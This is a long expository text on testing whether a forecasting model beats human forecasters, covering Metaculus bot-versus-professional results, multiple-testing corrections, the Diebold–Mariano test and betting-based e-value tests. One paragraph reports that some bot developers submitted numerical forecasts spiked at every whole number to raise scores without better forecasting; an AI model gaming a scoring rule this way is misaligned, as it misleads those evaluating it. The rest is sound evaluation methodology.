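*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus drew about a third of the questions at random for the professionals, which left 99 that both sides had answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days. Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other and scored both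 teams on the forecasts that stood when the question closed. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions the professionals had not answered and took the top ten. A bot that was lucky on those questions might get onto the team, but its luck would not carry over to the 99 questions in the comparison. The ranking used total scores because a bot that answers few questions can easily have a high average by chance.

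The head-to-head score on a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(m/h), where m is the bot team's probability and h is the professionals'. This is 100 times the score difference d under the logarithmic score, and it is positive when the bots did better. If the professionals gave 0.60 to an event that happened and the bots gave 0.49, the score is about −20.

| Season | Average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
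|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The average for summer 2026 and the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which determines the width of the interval.

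The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. The bots then improved by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025, when the teams shared 93 questions, and spring 2026. That gain is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Since then, the record has not shown which side is better. The average difference was closer to zero in summer than in spring, but the interval was wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the teams are nearly equal. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

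Averages also don't show how the bots caught up. In spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. An agency that counted wins would have concluded that the professionals were well ahead.

The earlier trend is harder to interpret because the bots were not the only thing that changed. The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025. Metaculus suggests that these may explain part of the bots' decline that year, since the bots did especially badly on them in the second quarter. The professionals may also have improved, because they had had several seasons to learn to work together.

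These scores don't measure any single model, because Metaculus chose a new bot team each season and developers could change their bots during a season, for instance by switching to a newer language model. In spring, the top-ranked bot would have scored −4.51 on its own, compared with −1.25 for the team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did so in summer. An agency that wanted to rely on one bot would need that bot's own record.

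It would also need to know which version produced each forecast. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged within a season, but between seasons it changed the prompt and search tool of its GPT-4o bot, and OpenAI slightly changed the model itself. A score averaged over such changes doesn't measure the performance of any single version, and the version available at the end of the record may have made only the last few forecasts.

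Equal treatment extends to how the two sides submit their answers. On numerical questions, some developers submitted distributions with a spike at every whole number, which raised their bots' scores without improving the forecasts. Human forecasters could hardly draw such distributions by hand on the website. Metaculus now changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

### Who chooses the questions, and how many there really are

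If the planners chose the weeks for the comparison, they might pick those they understood best, and the model's developers would have the opposite incentive. Metaculus avoids this by choosing the questions itself and randomly selecting which ones the professionals answer. But it also enters its own bots, three of which were in the bot team in the second quarter of 2025, so it is not wholly neutral. The agency could ask a statistician from outside both teams to sample hospitals and weeks from the decisions it might hand over.

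Drawing the questions from those decisions matters as much as having a neutral person draw them. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's questions are not the kind that decision-makers bring to the company, and that some of its market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really data questions. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Traders already consider the answers to such questions nearly certain, so a good forecaster has little room to show skill. A list full of quiet summer weeks would leave just as little room.

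Questions also drop out after the forecasts are in. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026. If a hospital miscounts its admissions, someone who has not seen the forecasts should decide whether the agency discards that week. If an outcome becomes known only when someone acts on a forecast, the resolved questions are a biased sample even if none are discarded.

A record also contains less information when its questions are correlated. Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier record came from ten hospitals over ten weeks. The hospitals share an influenza wave, so a model that does well at one of them in a given week probably does well at the others. If the score differences of any two hospitals in the same week have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent questions. The record then contains about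 as much information as 27 independent questions. The standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.031, and the 95% interval for the model's advantage widens from (0.009, 0.071) to about (−0.02, 0.10), so the advantage is no longer significant.

Metaculus gives lower weights to some related questions when it ranks the bots. The questions it puts to the professionals all have full weight, so the intervals in the table treat them as independent. ForecastBench takes up to eight forecasts on each data-series question, for different dates, and these can all depend on the same movement in the series. Spreading the agency's 100 questions over 100 weeks would avoid most of the dependence between them but take two years, and adding more hospitals in the same ten weeks would help little.

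Clusters of related questions can also reward forecasters who gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. Suppose 50 of the questions depend entirely on who wins. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all of them has an average Brier loss of 0.25 whoever wins. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win has a loss of 0 or 1, for an expected loss of 0.5. Gambling doubles the expected loss but gives an even chance of a perfect score on these questions, so the leader of a large contest is quite likely to be a gambler.

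### Picking a winner from hundreds of entrants

With enough entrants, the leaders will have impressive records by chance alone. Suppose the agency tests 527 models, as many as in Dominus's analysis, and each is exactly as good as the planners. At the 5% level, the agency should expect about 26 false positives (527 × 0.05).

The best of these models would look better than a model with a real advantage. With the earlier forecasts of 0.6 from the planners and 0.8 from the model, neither has an advantage if the true chance is 0.7. Yet if each model is tested on its own 100 questions, the leader will typically show an average advantage of about 0.05, more than the 0.04 expected of the genuinely better model. Luck matters even more in small contests. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete, has only about fifty questions a season, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*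 treats a close finish in it as a statistical tie.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 527 tests, a model passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/527, or about 0.000095. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it greatly reduces power. On 100 questions, the agency would need to see at least 87 events instead of 78 before declaring a model better. If the true chance of each event is 0.8, power falls from 74% to about 5%.

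The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the models that pass, instead of the chance of having any. The agency sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/527, the second with 0.05 × 2/527 and so on. It finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and every model up to that point passes. The limit therefore loosens when many models clearly differ from the comparator. When Dominus tested for entrants that were worse than the market, 442 passed that test, and the limit for the last one was about 0.042.

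In the other direction, the smallest p-values were 0.004, for Cassi AI's system, and 0.017, for the superforecasters' median forecast. Their limits were about 0.0001 and 0.0002, so neither passed. Dominus also estimates how many entrants should appear to beat the market by luck. Entrants clearly worse than the market are very unlikely to do so, which leaves 90 whose true difference from the market might be zero. With 95% intervals, about two of those 90 (2.5%) should appear significantly better by chance, and two did.

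Dominus nevertheless argues that these two results deserve attention without any correction, because others had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the human standard on ForecastBench from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi AI's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had risen to the top of the leaderboard. The August analysis includes the questions that put it there. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after July.

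Another way to avoid the loss of power is to choose on one set of questions and test on another, as Metaculus does with its bot team. The agency could pick the best of the 527 models on this winter's questions and test only that model on 100 new ones next winter. With a single test, the ordinary 5% level applies, and power returns to 74%.

The same arithmetic applies whenever someone tests the same data in many ways. After the spring contest, Metaculus tested whether any of 33 features of the bots were related to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction. An agency that compares its model with the planners separately for each hospital, season and age group is also running many tests.

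Corrections work only if the agency knows how many attempts there were. A developer might try fifty versions of a model on past admissions, none better than the planners, and present only the most successful. If the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one version passed at the 5% level. The agency would see one model with one significant result and have no reason to correct anything. It should ask for the complete list of versions tried, or ignore the developer's record and start its own.

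## The Diebold–Mariano test and its successors

The standard errors in the earlier examples assume independent questions. Questions in a weekly record are rarely independent, because planners who underestimate an influenza wave this week will probably underestimate it next week too. In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the usual test for such records. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between questions close together in time.

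The test needs only the list of score differences, so it works for forecasts from surveys, expert judgement and proprietary models whose workings are undisclosed (Diebold, 2012, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*).

### From the average to the test statistic

Let d̄ be the average of n weekly score differences. Let γ₀ be the variance of a single difference, and γⱼ the covariance between two differences that lie j weeks apart. The variance of a sum contains every variance once and the covariance of every pair twice. There are n − j pairs that lie j weeks apart, so

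variance of d̄ = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(1 − 1/n)γ₁ + 2(1 − 2/n)γ₂ + …]

In a long record, the factors in round brackets are close to 1 for all the covariances that matter. The square bracket then becomes the long-run variance:

σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average divided by its estimated standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(σ̂²/n)

If the model and the team have the same expected loss, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the record is long. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal expected loss in favor of the model when DM exceeds 1.645. Economists usually run the two-sided test, which rejects when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

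Suppose the agency has one question a week for 100 weeks, with an average score difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the weeks are independent, the standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.01 and the statistic is 2.0, for a one-sided p-value of 0.023. Now suppose that differences one week apart have a correlation of 0.3, those two weeks apart 0.3² = 0.09, and so on. The long-run variance is then larger than γ₀ by the factor

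1 + 2(0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …) = 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86

The standard error rises to 0.0136, the statistic falls to about 1.47, and the p-value rises to 0.071, so the model no longer passes. The 100 weeks contain about as much information as 54 independent ones.

If the record covers several hospitals, the agency should average the score differences across hospitals within each week and then apply the test to the weekly averages. Otherwise the formula would treat score differences from hospitals that share one influenza wave as if they came from successive weeks.

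The derivation relies on what Diebold calls Assumption DM. The expected score difference must be the same on every question, the covariance between two differences must depend only on how far apart they are, and the variance must be finite and above zero. Diebold concedes that no economic series meets these conditions exactly, but suggests that score differences may come close because forecasters share much of their information. If an epidemic makes both the planners and the model less accurate by the same amount, the difference stays stable. If epidemics reduce the model's accuracy more than the planners', the expected difference changes with the season, and a single average no longer describes it. Diebold advises plotting the differences and checking them for trends and breaks.

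The statistic also penalises irregular gains. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that the variance treats unusually large wins and losses alike. If the model won a 101st question by a full Brier point, its average advantage would rise by almost half, from 0.020 to 0.030, but the statistic for independent weeks would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.15. This caution is useful to an overseer because one large success could easily be luck.

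### How much correlation to allow for

The agency doesn't know the covariances and has to estimate them from the same 100 weeks. It can't add up the estimates for every possible gap, because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the estimated long-run variance would always be zero. It has to leave out the estimates beyond some gap or give less weight to those for longer gaps.

For forecasts made k weeks ahead, Diebold and Mariano's original rule includes covariances between score differences up to k − 1 weeks apart. If the planners forecast four weeks ahead, there are always four forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, and one unexpected event can cause errors in all four. Score differences up to three weeks apart may therefore be correlated even if the forecasts are as good as possible.

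For forecasts one week ahead, the rule includes no correlations. In the example, it would ignore the correlation of 0.3 and give the agency the statistic of 2.0. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, list several reasons why correlation can last longer than the rule allows, including suboptimal forecasts and persistently wrong models. Both are likely in a comparison between planners and a model.

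A common alternative includes more weeks and gives them steadily declining weights. Including more weeks captures more of the correlation but makes the variance estimate noisier. "Fixed-smoothing" methods allow for this noise by raising the threshold that the statistic must pass. The table applies three choices to the example, assuming that the estimated correlations equal the true ones.

| Covariances included | Statistic | Two-sided 5% threshold |
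|---|---|---|
| None (the original rule, one week ahead) | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Up to 3 weeks apart, declining weights | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| Up to 12 weeks apart, declining weights, fixed smoothing | 1.51 | 2.35 |

The choice of test can also change the result on real data. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of American economic growth with a simple no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The difference was significant at the 5% level under three standard versions of the test, but not under four alternatives (three fixed-smoothing methods and a test on block averages). Shin and Schor recommend trusting the alternatives when the results conflict in this way.

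Their simulations support the advice. With 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, the original test rejected a true null hypothesis 16% of the time instead of 5%, while the two main fixed-smoothing tests did so about 5% of the time. Including more weeks without raising the threshold still gave false-positive rates of 10% to 12%. When Shin and Schor set all the tests to the same false-positive rate, the fixed-smoothing tests detected real differences about as often as the older ones. As with the score and the margin, the agency should choose its method in advance.

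### Short records and negative variances

In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two corrections for short records. The first multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/n) / n]

where k is again the number of steps ahead. The second takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is slightly higher than the normal one. For 100 forecasts one week ahead, the corrections hardly matter. The statistic of 2.0 becomes 1.99 and the two-sided threshold becomes 1.98. For 16 forecasts made six weeks ahead, the first correction alone cuts the statistic by about a third.

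These corrections fail when the estimated variance is negative. The original rule gives full weight to every covariance it includes, so negative covariances can outweigh γ₀. If forecasts look three weeks ahead and the estimated correlations at one and two weeks are both −0.3, the estimate is γ₀ × (1 − 1.2), or −0.2γ₀, which has no real square root. Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts six steps ahead it happened in about 20% of simulated records of 16 forecasts and in more than 40% of records of eight.

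Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test rejects equality. In the worst cases, this raised the false-positive rate of a nominal 10% test to almost 50%. Not rejecting when the estimate was negative produced fewer false positives, but the rate still reached about 16%, and the test often missed real differences.

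A more recent method, described in Coroneo and Iacone's *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2025), breaks the series of score differences into waves of different lengths and averages the strengths of the longest few. Each strength is a square, so the resulting estimate can't be negative. The threshold comes from a t distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as waves averaged. With 16 forecasts, the usual choice is two waves, which gives a two-sided 5% threshold of 2.78.

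Harvey and colleagues found this method best for forecasts more than one step ahead. At a nominal rate of 10%, its false-positive rate stayed below 12% except in some records of only eight forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, they recommend the 1997 version, which has more power in short records.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

Even the better variance estimates fail if the correlation is strong. In a 2021 working paper, Coroneo and Iacone simulated records of 100 score differences with no true advantage and tested them with the method based on waves. At a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring differences, the false-positive rate was close to the nominal 5%. At 0.9 it was 18%, and at 0.95 it was 33%. Strong correlation also reduced the test's power. The test almost always detected a given advantage at a correlation of 0.5, but detected the same advantage only 37% of the time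 at 0.9.

Strong correlation is most likely when one of the forecasters is crude. If the planners always forecast last winter's average, they will err in the same direction for months, and the score differences will change slowly. A model's superiority may therefore be harder to establish over a bad forecaster than over a good one. In Coroneo and Iacone's example from euro-area inflation, a simple statistical model forecasting two quarters ahead had an average squared error of 0.35, compared with 1.02 for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous ten years. With 44 quarters of data, this difference was not significant at the 5% level under the versions of the test that best control false positives.

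Even a long record can be inconclusive when the forecasters are nearly equal. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two groups of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast was slightly more accurate than both groups, but neither difference was significant. The paper rightly attributes this to a lack of statistical power.

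Rare events cause a more dangerous failure, because the test can strongly favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is about 1% each week, varying between 0.8% and 1.2%. The planners forecast this chance exactly, and the model always forecasts zero. The planners are better, but the model has the lower loss in any week without an epidemic. There is a 37% chance that 100 weeks will pass without one (0.99¹⁰⁰). The model's loss is then lower every week by a small, almost constant amount, and because the standard error is even smaller, the Diebold–Mariano statistic exceeds 40.

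*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of a limit that outcomes should rarely exceed. The probability of wrongly declaring one forecaster better can be at least as high as the probability that no outcome exceeds the limit during the record. The paper also proves that every valid test has almost no power when few outcomes exceed the limit. An agency that cares about epidemics should therefore measure the length of its record by the number of epidemics it contains rather than the number of weeks.

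### Testing whether the advantage is predictable

The Diebold–Mariano test concerns the average score difference. Under Giacomini and White's stricter null hypothesis, nothing known when the forecasts are made can predict which will be more accurate. To test this, the agency lists facts it knows at that time, such as whether the coming week is a holiday. If the null hypothesis is true, none of these facts is related to the score difference d, and multiplying d by any of them gives a series that averages about zero. The test checks all these averages together.

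In the earlier example, the model was better by 0.04 in ordinary weeks and worse by 0.04 in holiday weeks. Suppose the record contains 50 weeks of each kind, with a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is then zero. When the facts simply sort the weeks into groups, Giacomini and White's statistic is the sum over the groups of

(sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

For the ordinary weeks this is 2²/0.58, or about 6.9, and the holiday weeks give the same. The total of 13.8 is well above 5.99, the chi-squared distribution's 5% threshold for two groups, and the p-value is about 0.001.

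Giacomini and White suggest regressing d on these facts and, each week, using the forecaster with the lower predicted loss. If the pattern in the example lasted, the agency's average loss would be 0.02 lower than with either forecaster alone.

The test may miss patterns that the agency's listed facts don't capture, and irrelevant facts reduce its power. A rejection also does not show that the model is better, since the model's poor holiday forecasts contribute as much to the statistic as its good forecasts on ordinary days.

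For forecasts one week ahead, the test's variance estimate needs no covariances, because under the null hypothesis past score differences can't predict future ones. The test also allows the distribution of the data to change over time, which Assumption DM does not. But leaving out the covariances is a weakness if the agency wants to know about the average score difference. In the first example, where the average is 0.02 and the correlation is 0.3, Giacomini and White's test with only a constant gives a statistic of 3.85, just above the threshold of 3.84. The test rejects equality even though the evidence of an average advantage is weak once the standard error allows for the correlation. This illustrates Zhu and Timmermann's objection that the null hypothesis almost never holds, and they propose a different procedure for testing averages.

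### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold complains that many researchers use his test for a purpose he did not intend. They fit two models to the first part of a sample they already have in full, forecast the rest, and use the test to decide which model is better. He argues that this wastes data. Established methods for comparing models use the whole sample and penalize complexity, which guards against overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit accidents in the data. He adds that splitting the sample protects poorly against overfitting, since a researcher can try many models and many places to split.

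Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, reply that spurious results are much harder to obtain in out-of-sample tests. Suppose a model contains four irrelevant predictors. On average, its total squared error, in units of the error variance, will be 4 lower than the true model's on the data used to fit it and 4 higher on new data. In their simulation with 50 observations, a single such model had a 5% chance of beating the true one by a "significant" margin on the data used to fit it. To have the same chance on new data, a researcher had to try all 4,845 possible choices of four predictors from 20. However, Hansen and Timmermann accept Diebold's warning about the split and report that searching for a favourable split can more than quadruple a 5% false-positive rate.

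The dispute matters less to an agency that collects forecasts before the outcomes. It has no earlier data to split, and it can't apply a complexity penalty to a team of planners. If nobody changes the model during the record, the comparison is the kind for which Diebold intended the test. The result then applies only to that trained model, not to the method used to train it. Coroneo and Iacone cite an example by the economist Michael McCracken in which the average score difference depends on the data used for the first fit, however long the record. A new model trained in the same way on other data could therefore perform differently.

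If the developers retrain the model during the record, its expected advantage may change, which would violate Assumption DM. Diebold thinks the change may be small enough to ignore when a model's parameters settle down as data accumulate. Giacomini and White's test allows for retraining, but their proof requires each version to use no more than a fixed amount of recent data. This excludes a hospital model that trains on a growing archive of past winters.

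### Looking at the results more than once

All these tests assume that the agency fixed the length of the record in advance. Henzi and Ziegel simulated repeated looks at a record of 600 independent questions on which two forecasts differed at random. At the edge of the null hypothesis, the true chance always lay halfway between the two forecasts, so neither was better. The Diebold–Mariano test is essentially an ordinary t-test when questions are independent, and a one-sided t-test run only at the end of the record rejected the null about 5% of the time, as it should. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 questions and stopped at the first significant result, the rejection rate rose to 12%.

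Each look at the data is another chance for a false positive. Four tests on separate data would produce at least one 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The figure is lower here because later looks reuse the earlier data. A longer record doesn't lower the error rate, which depends on the number of looks and their spacing. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain. Better variance estimates don't help either, because the questions were already independent.

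The agency can also look at the data repeatedly without realizing it. Henzi and Ziegel point out that researchers often try a method on a small part of their data and continue only if the results are promising. The agency does the same if it extends a pilot at one hospital because the model did well, then includes the pilot's results in the final test.

If the agency knows it will look four times, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and test at the 1.25% level each time. The one-sided threshold then rises from 1.645 to 2.24, and even the statistic of 2.0 from the example with independent weeks would fall below it. A planning team that sees new results every Monday would need a far higher threshold, or an anytime-valid test, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level however often the team looks.

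## Testing by betting on the predictor against the overseer

An agency that wants to check its results every Monday can test the model by betting on it. The agency starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each week's admissions, at odds that would be fair if the model were no better than the planners. If the model is no better, no betting system can make the stake grow on average, so a stake that has grown twentyfold is strong evidence that the model is better.

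Jean Ville analysed such betting games in 1939, and Glenn Shafer has recently promoted them as a general way of testing hypotheses. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) sets out the rules. In each round, the statistician designs a ticket that costs 1 and never pays less than zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket's expected payoff, given everything seen so far, must be at most 1. She puts all her capital into the ticket and reinvests the payoff, so her capital is the product of the payoffs so far.

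In the running example, the team forecasts 0.6 and the model 0.8, and the model is no better than the team if the true chance is 0.7 or less. The agency could buy a ticket that pays 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, if admissions pass the number and 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, if they do not. At a chance of exactly 0.7, the expected payoff is

0.7 × (0.8/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.2/0.3) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

Each week, the bet multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.7 if admissions pass the number and by 0.2/0.3 if they don't. The expected multiplier is 1 when the chance of passing is 0.7 and below 1 when the chance is lower, so the bet is never favourable while the null hypothesis holds. If admissions pass the number in 80 weeks out of 100, a starting stake of 1 ends at (0.8/0.7)⁸⁰ × (0.2/0.3)²⁰, or about 13.1.

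### E-values, e-processes and Ville's inequality

The final stake is an e-value, a nonnegative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are unlikely under the null hypothesis, by Markov's inequality. Let P be the probability under the null hypothesis that the e-value is 20 or more. Those cases contribute at least 20 × P to the expected value, and the other cases can't reduce it because an e-value is never negative. Since the expected value is at most 1, P is at most 1/20. In general, the probability of an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α. For the stake of 13.1, the bound is 1/13.1, or about 7.6%.

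Markov's inequality covers a single check at a time fixed in advance. An e-process is a running series of numbers that gives an e-value at whatever time the agency stops, provided the agency bases its decision to stop only on what it has seen so far. It may stop because the stake has reached 20, because the budget has run out or because a manager has lost patience.

A series of e-values is not necessarily an e-process. Suppose the agency looked at each week's payoff separately instead of multiplying the payoffs together. Each payoff is an e-value, but an agency that stopped in the first week when admissions passed the number would always report 1.14, so the expected value of its report would be above 1. The running product avoids this problem because it includes the earlier losing weeks.

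For such a product, Ville's inequality gives a much stronger guarantee than Markov's. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the agency stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 20. Not betting is equivalent to a fair bet that always pays 1, so the stake on any given date is still an e-value. If the stake has reached 20 by that date, it is still at least 20, and Markov's inequality limits the probability of that to 5%. The limit is the same for every date, so it also holds for a game without end.

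The agency can therefore check the stake every Monday for years and declare the model better the first time the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive across all the checks.

### Henzi and Ziegel's test

The ticket in the example comes from a general formula. Henzi and Ziegel multiply the stake on each question by

1 + λd/K

Here d is the score difference, and K is its size under the outcome that favours the overseer. The agency chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, before the outcome. In the example, d is +0.12 if admissions pass the number and −0.28 if they do not, so K is 0.28. Because d is divided by K, the agency loses a fraction λ of its stake when the outcome favours the overseer. With λ = 1/3, the stake is multiplied by 1 + (1/3)(0.12/0.28), or 1.14, if admissions pass the number and by 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, if they do not.

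Each of the payoffs above is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For the Brier score, let c be the midpoint of the two forecasts and η the probability the agency bases its bet on. The multiplier is η/c if the event happens and (1 − η)/(1 − c) if it does not. When the model's forecast is higher, η must be above c, and λ equals (η − c)/(1 − c). When the model's forecast is lower, η must be below c, and the stake grows in the weeks without the event. If the two forecasts are equal, the stake does not change.

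The denominator depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 are equally good at a chance of about 0.707, so this figure replaces 0.7. Using the team's own forecast as the denominator, which gives a ratio of 0.8/0.6 or 0.2/0.4, would be a mistake. At a chance of 0.7, where the two forecasters have the same expected Brier score, the expected multiplier would be 0.7 × 1.33 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.08, so the agency would expect to gain 8% a week from a model with no advantage. Henzi and Ziegel use this ratio to test the much stronger hypothesis that the team is at least as good under every proper score.

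The test needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Once both forecasts for a question have been made, the current stake and λ are known. Under the strong null, the expected value of d at that moment is zero or less, so the expected multiplier is at most 1 and the expected new stake is no larger than the current one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier question. Since the stake started at 1, its expected value after any number of questions is at most 1.

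The weeks don't have to be independent or even similar for this argument to hold. An epidemic may change the chances, the planners may learn from their mistakes, and the developers may retrain the model after a bad month. Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, this test does not require estimating a variance. The agency only has to fix its bet before the outcome and know the results of its earlier bets. But the argument applies the null hypothesis to every question, so a large stake refutes only the strong null, and the model may have been better only some of the time.

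Henzi and Ziegel compared a statistical method for forecasting the next day's rain at Brussels airport with a simpler variant that ignored how much the underlying weather simulations disagreed. The average Brier scores were 0.117 and 0.118, respectively. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.07, while the e-value was about 130. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the difference between these results to the different null hypotheses, since even small advantages on particular days eventually add up to evidence against the claim that the simpler method is at least as good every day.

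The same study shows how much time early stopping can save. In another comparison of next-day forecasts, covering about half of a ten-year archive, the e-value passed 10 after 9% of the data at one airport, 27% at another, and 85% at Zurich.

### How much to bet

Any λ between 0 and 1 keeps the false-positive guarantee, but a poor choice can make the test useless. If the event's true chance is 0.8 each week, the expected stake grows fastest when the agency risks everything each week (λ = 1). But the stake would then fall to zero in the first week without the event and stay there. The chance of it lasting 25 weeks is 0.4%.

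A better aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of the multiplier, a strategy named after John Kelly, who studied it in 1956. Stakes multiply, so their logarithms add, and over a long record the average logarithm determines whether the stake grows or shrinks. The best bet under this criterion sets η equal to the true chance. If that chance is 0.8, the average growth is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.0257

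per question. The table compares this bet with a more cautious one and a bolder one.

| Bet set at η | Share risked (λ) | Growth if true chance is 0.70 | Growth if 0.75 | Growth if 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.0064 | +0.0062 | +0.0187 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.0282 | −0.0012 | +0.0257 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.1537 | −0.0862 | −0.0187 |

If the true chance is 0.75, the model's forecast of 0.8 is overconfident but still better than the team's. An agency that bets at 0.8 loses in the long run, while one that bets at 0.75 gains about 0.006 per question. Betting too boldly can therefore hide a real advantage. Excess caution does less harm, since a bet at 0.75 still gains 0.0187 per question if the true chance is 0.8.

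The agency doesn't know the true chance, but it can base its bet on a probability between the midpoint and the model's forecast. In the rain study, Henzi and Ziegel used a quarter of the established method's forecast plus three quarters of the new method's. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 0.75. The rule also makes the bets small when the forecasts nearly agree. In their simulations, bets of this kind had almost as much power as bets based on the true chance, and clearly more than bets that assumed the new forecaster was exactly right.

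The agency can also divide its stake between several bets. Suppose it puts half on always betting at 0.75 and half on always betting at 0.8. The total is still a valid e-process, because the average of two e-processes based on the same information is also an e-process. If the true chance is 0.75 and the event happens in 750 weeks out of 1,000, the bet at 0.8 shrinks a full stake to about 0.3, while the bet at 0.75 multiplies it by about 475. The divided stake ends near 238. However long the record, the agency ends with at least half of what the better bet would have produced alone, whereas a bad single bet keeps losing as the record grows.

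The agency can also learn its bets from earlier results. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) do this in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* to test whether events happen as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply. They place no bets on the first ten observations, because estimates from so little data are unstable. They also hold back 1/t of the stake at observation t (5% at the twentieth) to avoid losing everything. The guarantee still holds under such rules if each bet uses only outcomes already known.

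### Outcomes that arrive late

The argument so far requires each week's result to arrive before the next bet. If the planners and the model forecast two weeks ahead, the agency has to bet on week 3 before it knows week 2's result, and multiplying all the payoffs is no longer valid. Suppose that one influenza wave determines both weeks, so that admissions pass the number in both or in neither, and that the chance of passing it is 0.7 given what anyone knows when making either forecast. The model is no better than the team, but the expected product of the two payoffs is 0.7 × 1.14² + 0.3 × 0.67², or about 1.05.

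Henzi and Ziegel solve this by separating the odd weeks from the even ones. By the time the agency bets on week 4, it knows the result of week 2, so it can safely multiply the payoffs within each series. It then averages the two products. For forecasts made k weeks ahead, it needs k series.

This averaging lowers the e-value, because each series contains only part of the evidence. If the 80 successes in 100 weeks are spread evenly, the e-value is 13.1 with one series, 3.6 with two, and 1.7 with five. The same effect appears in the rain study at Zurich, where Henzi and Ziegel again compared the statistical method with its simpler variant. For forecasts one day ahead, the e-value was 62 and the Diebold–Mariano p-value was 0.0003. For forecasts five days ahead, the p-value was 0.0002, but the e-value was only 2.4.

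Delay also restricts when the agency can stop. Suppose the agency learns from the wards how a bet will end while the bet is still open. If it stops when the bet is going to lose and waits when it is going to win, it keeps a stake of 1 in the first case and gets 1.14 in the second. With a 0.7 chance of winning, its expected stake is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.14 ≈ 1.1, even though the model has no advantage. Arnold and colleagues point out that the average of the series is therefore not generally an e-process.

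The general problem arises whenever a decision to stop uses information that the bets' guarantee does not cover. Choe and Ramdas (2024) demonstrate this in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. They simulated 10,000 sequences of purely random events and tested them for randomness with bets that were valid only if the decision to stop depended on certain summaries of the data. When they instead stopped after seeing five non-events in a row, the average e-value was 1.39.

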